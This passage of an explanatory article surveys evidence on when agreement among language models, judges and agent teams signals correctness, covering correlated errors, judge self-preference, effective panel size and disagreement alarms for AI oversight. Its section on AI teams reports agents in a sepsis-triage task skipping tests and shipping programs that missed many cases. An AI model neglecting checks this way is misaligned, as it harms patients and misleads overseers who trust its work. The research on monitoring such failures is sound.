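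Agents can also benefit from knowing how reliable their peers are. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with either a strong or a poor track record on similar questions. The track record influenced all three models more than the title did. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that Qwen would adopt the peer's answer by about 1.75, while changing the title from member of the public to professor multiplied them by only 1.08. This is sensible, because a good record is a better reason to defer than a title. But the researchers invented the records, and a real system would have to measure them.

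Different roles may help too, although the evidence is weak. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate scored 84% on professional medicine questions and voting scored 82%, a difference of only five correct answers out of 272. Nguyen and colleagues also used medical roles, but found that consultation was no more accurate than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. On the English questions it was 0.9–4.4 points less accurate, even though it used nine calls to the model instead of five.

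The agents' first votes are useful even if the agents later discuss the question. Recording them takes no extra work, and a hospital could use them to decide which answers a clinician should check. Some errors would still be missed, because models can make the same mistake without any discussion. In the consultation experiment, the first votes were unanimous and wrong on 5–19% of questions.

The system could also skip discussion whenever the first three votes agree. Its accuracy would stay within 0.4 points of the full consultation's, and it would need an average of 4.5–7 calls per question instead of nine.

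Nguyen and colleagues also tested asking the model five times and consulting only if fewer than four answers matched. On the English questions, this was 1.2–4.2 points more accurate than always consulting, but no more accurate than taking the most common of the five answers. Consultation clearly improved on that vote in only one of the six combinations of model and question set. In that case, Llama-3.1-8B consulted on 44% of the Vietnamese questions, and its accuracy on the whole set rose from 49.7% to 51.7%.

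## Language models that grade one another's answers

Developers often have more language model answers to grade than people can read, so they have other models grade them. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Some judges mark a single answer right or wrong, and others choose the better of two. If several judges approve an answer, or if a model gives the same answer every time it is asked, people often take the agreement as a sign that the answer is correct.

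The models don't need to talk to each other, so discussion doesn't change their votes as it changed agents' votes in the medical consultations. However, they are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they could make the same mistakes separately.

### When a model agrees with itself

The simplest check is to ask one model the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The 53 members of a graduate course had collected these answers by asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest came from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

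The models were more likely to be right when more of their 50 answers matched, but the link was weak. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and test. In the table of GPQA results, a model counts as right if its most common answer was right.

| Model | Right overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong in those cases |
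|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself the most, but it was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. It was right in 52% of its high-agreement cases and 48% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no indication that an answer was correct. If 80% agreement were as reliable as an 80% probability shared by ideal agents, at most 20% of the high-agreement answers would be wrong.

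Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, these drops are uncertain. But both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. A model that prefers certain positions can repeat an answer 50 times because of where it is listed, whether or not it is right.

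Having more people ask the same model doesn't solve the problem. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave everyone who asked a confident wrong answer, although the answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions. Agreement was still useful for saving money. In a simulation, Ding stopped asking a question once the answers had clearly converged, which took 60% fewer answers on average without increasing the error rate.

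The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and have no separate reasoning stage, so these error rates may not apply to current models. Ding also asked three newer Claude models each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that a newer model can also be consistently wrong.

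### When different models make the same mistake

Agreement between models from different companies seems like better evidence, because a quirk of one company's model may not affect another's. Ding tested this on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14. Given how often each model picked each letter, they would have matched on about 38% by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be a coincidence.

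In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% of the time on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

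Models from the same company or with the same architecture more often gave the same wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option, but whatever the cause, the shared mistakes make the models' agreement less informative.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 20% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on the right answer 60% of the time and on a wrong one 12% of the time, so an answer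 they agree on is right 83% of the time.

Shared mistakes can also make a vote among many models less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without an answer key couldn't tell which model to believe.

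Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 57 that the judge also gets right. Both get 17 wrong, and on 10 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge therefore gives the weaker model a score of 67 instead of 60.

A model that is better than the judge can lose marks in the same way. If it answers 90 questions correctly, including 78 of the 80 that the judge got right, the judge rejects its other 12 correct answers. Even if the judge accepts five of the model's wrong answers, the model scores only 83. In the experiment, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

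### Judges that favour similar models or themselves

Judges may give higher scores to models that resemble them. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first measured how similar pairs of models were. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so the researchers adjusted for this with the formula

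similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The observed agreement takes account of the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects which wrong answers the models find plausible.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

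This pattern may arise because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given, which doesn't require it to recognise or prefer a similar model. The experiment shows a correlation in older open models, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Earlier researchers reported that language models acting as judges often chose their own answer over a better one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these judges were unsure, because a model that can't answer a question may also struggle to compare two answers to it. They showed each judge its own inferior answer beside a better one and recorded the probability that it would choose its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer, repeated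 the test, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

The table gives results for four judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | How much more than for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
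| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still preferred their own answers, and among the Qwen2.5 models in the table, the larger ones did so more. On AlpacaEval, however, three other language models decided which answers were inferior, so mistakes those models shared could have affected the results.

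Self-preference may also depend on the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in a model that judged summaries, including its own. Its scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the consensus of the other three judges. But only one model judged its own work, and the test could have missed a small effect. The judges differed much more over another model, Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o mini rated it 13–16 points above the consensus, and GPT-OSS-120b rated it 10–15 points below.

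Developers can stop a model from grading its own answers, but it may still grade those of another model in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore looks for preferences between model families, using judges that never score their own answers. It also cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges favoured their own family when marking answers against a list of criteria.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

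Judges with correlated errors are worth fewer independent judges than their number suggests. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent judges, r is zero and the variance is v divided by the number of judges. The panel's average is therefore as reliable as that of

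n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Batra and colleagues used the same formula for their three debating agents. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 9/5, or 1.8. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
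| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula assumes that all judges have the same weight and the same error variance. If judges can only be right or wrong, equal error rates make the variances equal. The formula also assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation, but if the variances are equal, using the average correlation gives the same answer. It describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

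Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

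Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the items. But even on those 179, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. On another test, where judges chose the better of two responses and the right choices were fixed in advance, it was equivalent to 2.0.

Errors can also be correlated just because some items are harder than others. Kohli drew ten human answers at random for each item, so only differences between items could make their errors correlated. The ten answers were worth 4.0–5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. Differences in difficulty therefore matter a good deal, but the models' answers were worth fewer independent ones, which suggests that the models also share particular mistakes.

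Using models from different companies helped very little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that pairing models from different families changed how often they agreed on a wrong verdict by less than one percentage point.

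*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model, built for making decisions. The paper suggests that the errors may be correlated because the judges read instructions too literally, have similar training, avoid giving top marks or don't know the human markers' unstated conventions, but its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

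Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0–2.2 independent ones when answers were counted as right or wrong. The same panels were equivalent to 2.3–3.8 people when measured by how closely the spread of their answers matched that of people's answers. The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is used for.

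Li and colleagues had some success choosing judges that were less alike. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. The panels' effective size, measured by how varied the judges' errors were, rose by 25–56%, but their accuracy rose by only 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The researchers also needed human answers to choose the replacements.

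### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30% of them. Exactly one judge is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more of the questions. We can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. In general,

first judge's error rate + second judge's error rate = d + 2b

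where d is the share of questions on which they disagree and b is the share on which both are wrong. If they never disagree, d is zero and the equation tells us nothing about b. Both judges could be right every time or wrong every time.

Shared errors are part of b, so they make the judges look better. The table shows two judges who are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Wrong when they agree |
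|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 21% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The judges' error rates add up to 60% in every row. Their disagreements show that this total is at least 42% when their errors are independent, but only that it is at least 21% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this reasoning to build alarms for AI judges. A user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no answer key would let all the judges meet it. The alarm can work even if we know only how often each judge gave each verdict.

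In one example, two judges compare 25 pairs of responses. A panel of human researchers prefers the first response in five pairs and the second in ten, and calls the other ten ties. GPT-4 prefers the first in four pairs and the second in 18, and calls the other three ties. Suppose each pair has a correct label (first better, second better or tie), and both judges are right on more than two thirds of the pairs with each label. GPT-4 chose the first response only four times, so the first can be better in at most five pairs. The panel chose the second only ten times, so the second can be better in at most 14. GPT-4 called only three ties, so at most four pairs can be ties. These limits add up to only 23 pairs, so at least one judge must be right on two thirds or fewer of the pairs with some label.

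The paper gives a stricter limit, 46% instead of two thirds, but this seems to be a mistake. If the first response were better in six pairs and the second in 15, with four ties, both judges could be right on at least two thirds of the pairs in every category.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning. The method can't identify the bad judge, and agreement between judges on wrong answers never triggers it.

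### When each agent leaves the checking to others

Having several agents can also reduce how much checking anyone does. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

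In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

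With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1–5 points with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it failed to flag some patients or try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders may fail to help in an emergency.

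The gap averaged 24 points across all five models. It shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix, so these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. This is strong evidence that less checking contributed to the gap, but the researchers did not experimentally vary these behaviours, and they relied on another language model to identify them from the agents' transcripts.

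The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams did 3–17 points worse, but differences in checking consistently explained part of the gap only for Claude Opus 4.7. The study covered only Claude models, so teams using other companies' models may behave differently.

Asking agents to approve each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Even if reviewers have approved all eight parts of a program, a user should still ask whether anyone has tested them together.

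### Deference or shared error

Two models that separately give the same wrong answer haven't deferred to each other, because neither considered the other's opinion. In the judging experiment by Kim and colleagues, the judges had answered every question before any grading began, so the wrong answers they accepted were shared errors, not the result of deference.

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the judges read another model's answer before deciding whether it was right, so some may have been persuaded by it. A researcher could check this by having each judge answer the question first. If the judge gave the same wrong answer, the error was shared. If it gave a different answer and then accepted the wrong one, it may have deferred to the other model or been unsure and guessed.

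The user also has to decide how far to defer to the judges. On questions like Kohli's, a unanimous verdict from the nine judges warrants about 91% confidence, whereas a user who treated the judges as independent would be almost certain. This figure comes from comparing the judges' verdicts with human answers, so users need a sample of questions with trusted answers to find the figure for their own panel.
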